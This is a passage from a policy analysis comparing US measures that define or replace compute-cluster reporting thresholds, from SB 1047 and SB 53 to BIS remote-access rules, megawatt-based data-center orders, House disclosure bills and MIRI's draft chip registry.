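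Two of the changes are improvements. "At least" adds the comparison that the order left out. "Can be used for" makes clear that a cluster counts even if its owner only runs finished models on it, which was already the better reading of the order.

However, the second change also affected which speeds could count. In the order, "for training AI" directly follows the speed, so a company could argue that only speeds useful in training counted. In the bill, the phrase describes the machines. Since the bill, like the order, didn't specify a precision, an official could use the fastest speed on the datasheet, including sparsity, for any cluster able to train AI. On that reading, 25,300 H100s would have met the definition, a quarter of the number needed at 16 bits without sparsity.

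California also dropped the single-datacenter condition, shortly before BIS did the same in its proposed rule. Both changes risked treating all of a cloud company's sites as one cluster. California's definition did not require any of the machines to be in the state.

The loose boundary would have done less harm here than in a federal reporting rule, because of what the bill asked operators to do. They did not have to tell the state that a cluster existed, where it was or how fast it was. Their duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train what the bill called a covered model. The operator then needed written procedures to:

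- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check each time the customer used that much computing power again
- keep the internet addresses the customer connected from, with dates and times
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request
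- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

A large cloud company would have been covered however officials drew the boundaries of its clusters, and a customer who rented a few dozen chips would not have triggered any reporting requirement. Operators faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million for related violations.

Unlike the order, SB 1047 would have made the operator find out who was training models on its machines. But the state would have received that information only if the attorney general asked for it, so the state could not have used the bill to track the industry's overall capacity.

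It also left out some clusters large enough to train a covered model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or an expensive modification of such a model. A cluster of 33,700 H100s could train a model that large in about three months but would reach only a third of the speed threshold at 16 bits. Its operator would have had no duty to check the customer.

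The cost condition would have excluded other customers. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, one H100 would take about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost $140 million and the model would be covered. A customer who reached 40% of peak speed at 8 bits would need half the hours and pay about $70 million, so the model would not be covered. Falling prices would have excluded more customers over time, unless the state used its power to revise the number of operations and the legislature also changed the cost condition.

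In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not separately object to the checks on cloud customers, so the cluster definition failed because it was part of the vetoed bill.

A group of U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney proposed something similar in April 2024. Their framework would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of hardware for AI development to vet their customers and report large purchases or uses to a federal overseer. It left the amount of hardware to be set later. A bill based on the framework was introduced that December and lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. No American law in force is known to contain the order's definition, although Chaudhry's proposed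 chip registry would have restored it word for word.

### What took its place

The table lists the main American measures since the revocation that depend on computing power or electrical capacity, together with a proposed international agreement. TPP, a metric used in export controls, is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
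|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, by a large developer | Similar to California's | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers submit models to a federal testing program | Not enacted |
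| January 2025 chip-export framework | Exports of AI chips, with national limits in TPP | Exporters need licenses | Unenforced since May 2025; mostly rescinded November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP supplied to customers based in China and certain other places | Exporters need a license for the chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14318 | A data center project needing more than 100 megawatts for AI | None; opens access to faster permits and federal support | In force |
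| Data Center Oversight Act (House bill) | Operating a large data center | Operators disclose ownership, energy and water use | Introduced October 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (House bill) | An AI data center above 50 megawatts | Yearly environmental report | Proposed |
| MIRI's draft international agreement | Chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Registration and monitoring | No government has adopted it |

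#### Laws on developers

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first. The new law kept the figure of 10^26 operations but dropped the cluster definition and all of the first bill's requirements for operators. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. The only computing cluster in the law is CalCompute, a public cluster that a state panel is supposed to plan.

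New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A company like CoreWeave that owns large clusters and only rents them out would have nothing to report under either state's law. The two laws replace part of the order's requirement to report on models, but not its requirement to report computing clusters.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also impose no duties on hardware owners who train no models. It would put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced models and forbid developers to release one without taking part, which is much stricter than anything in the order.

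#### Limits on exported chips

BIS's January 2025 framework for chip exports, widely called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out five days before the revocation. It capped most countries' imports of advanced AI chips at 790 million TPP each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The cap equaled about 50,000 H100s, half the number a single American site needed to meet the order's cluster definition at 16-bit precision.

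The framework handled measurement far better than the order, because TPP takes precision into account and counting by country removed the need to decide which machines formed a cluster. But it counted only chips that left the United States, so it could not have shown who had the capacity to train a powerful model there.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, after protests from companies and allied governments. The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. BIS formally rescinded most of the framework only in November 2026, 22 months after publishing it. A finished cluster rule might also have stayed on the books without effect.

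The rescission was part of a new rule on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from using data centers in third countries to rent chips they could not import. Until then the agency had held that selling computing time was not an export. It took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

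The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs is the measure in force that comes closest to the cluster definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also counts companies whose parent is based in one of those places.

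By this measure, 12 million TPP equals the performance of about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the order's threshold at 16 bits. That is 300 of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, or just over four full racks. One rack of 72 Rubin chips is under the limit, but two racks exceed it. A low limit makes sense because the rule is meant to restrict particular customers, whereas the order was meant to find the largest sites.

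The rule also defines the boundary of a cluster differently, adding up computing power at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Network speed is not a criterion. Two halls joined by a fast cable but working on separate jobs would probably count separately, while distant sites working together would count as one. This fits the way companies now train models better than the order's definition did, but it is harder to check because an official would have to know how the operator runs the sites as well as how they are wired. The firm advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS might add them together, and to consider separating the machines that serve customers in the listed countries.

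The remote-access rule covers chips whose use changes after export, regardless of who holds them by then, whereas the draft reporting rule arguably missed clusters already running. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule requires some reporting, but on shipments. It newly requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and exempts certain sales to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has posted instructions for these reports on its website. An American company that builds a cluster in Ohio for American customers has nothing to report under the rule, whatever the cluster's size.

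#### Megawatts instead of operations

In his last week in office, Biden signed another order, on building AI infrastructure, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 17 January. It offered federal land for large data centers and defined a "frontier" data center as one that could be used to develop a model that roughly matched the best of its time in performance or in the computing used to train it. Because the definition had no fixed number, it wouldn't go out of date, but the owner of a data center that only just qualified couldn't have been sure of being covered. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318.

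Under Trump's order, a data center project qualifies for support if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. Projects can also qualify in other ways, such as through an investment of at least $500 million. The power threshold is close in size to the old cluster definition. At 16 bits, Nvidia's 100-megawatt reference design for Rubin chips reaches 160% of the speed threshold in Biden's order. A site using H100s and drawing 100 megawatts in total, including cooling, would have reached about 55%. Biden's order gave a company just below the threshold a small reason to stay there, while Trump's gives it a reason to build more.

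A power test is also easier to report against, because a meter measures megawatts and nobody has to choose a precision or decide whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. It also partly keeps up with technology. The power needed for a given computing speed falls by about 30% a year, so a fixed number of megawatts represents roughly 43% more computing each year. The largest sites are growing faster than that, so a power threshold would still cover more of them over time, but less quickly than the order's fixed speed.

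Two House bills from the fall of 2026 would require data centers to file reports, both because of concerns about electricity, water and the environment. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on 29 October. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the act would have the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers. Operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and what costs might be passed on to utility customers. They would also have to say whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, and whether the site was within 1,000 feet of a school, national park, hospital or home.

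This would give the public some of what Biden's order would have given officials in confidence. The bill does not require companies to report computing power, but anyone could estimate it from a site's energy use, as Epoch AI does. Companies could also face much larger fines, up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, compared with a maximum of $10,000 for ignoring a BIS survey. Villasenor's worry about a target list would apply more strongly to this bill, since an attacker would not have to steal the data.

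Under the other bill, from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, the owner of any AI data center above 50 megawatts would have to file a yearly report on its environmental effects with the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). With the chips in Colossus 2, a site needs about 60 megawatts, cooling included, to reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, so the bill would cover any such site that met the order's definition. That won't be true of newer sites for long, because by Nvidia's figures a site with Rubin chips can reach the same speed on about 14 megawatts.

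No known federal bill or energy survey requires reporting on the basis of computing speed itself. If the current Congress does not pass both House bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, any bill not passed will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

#### A registry for very small clusters

The most demanding successor is a November 2025 draft international agreement from MIRI, the nonprofit that had asked BIS for more detailed cluster reports. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI before people know how to control it. Countries that joined would have to locate and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring the chips into monitored facilities.

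The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work together. The order required both a shared location and a fast network. Because the draft requires only one of its three conditions, an owner could not avoid registration by splitting a building into two networks, or one network between two buildings. But the definition is also very broad. A company with three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one room would have to register them, and so would the owner of a single rack of Blackwell chips. Many university laboratories and mid-sized companies have that much hardware, so the order's main defense against complaints about burden, that only a few very rich companies would ever have to file, would not apply to MIRI's registry.
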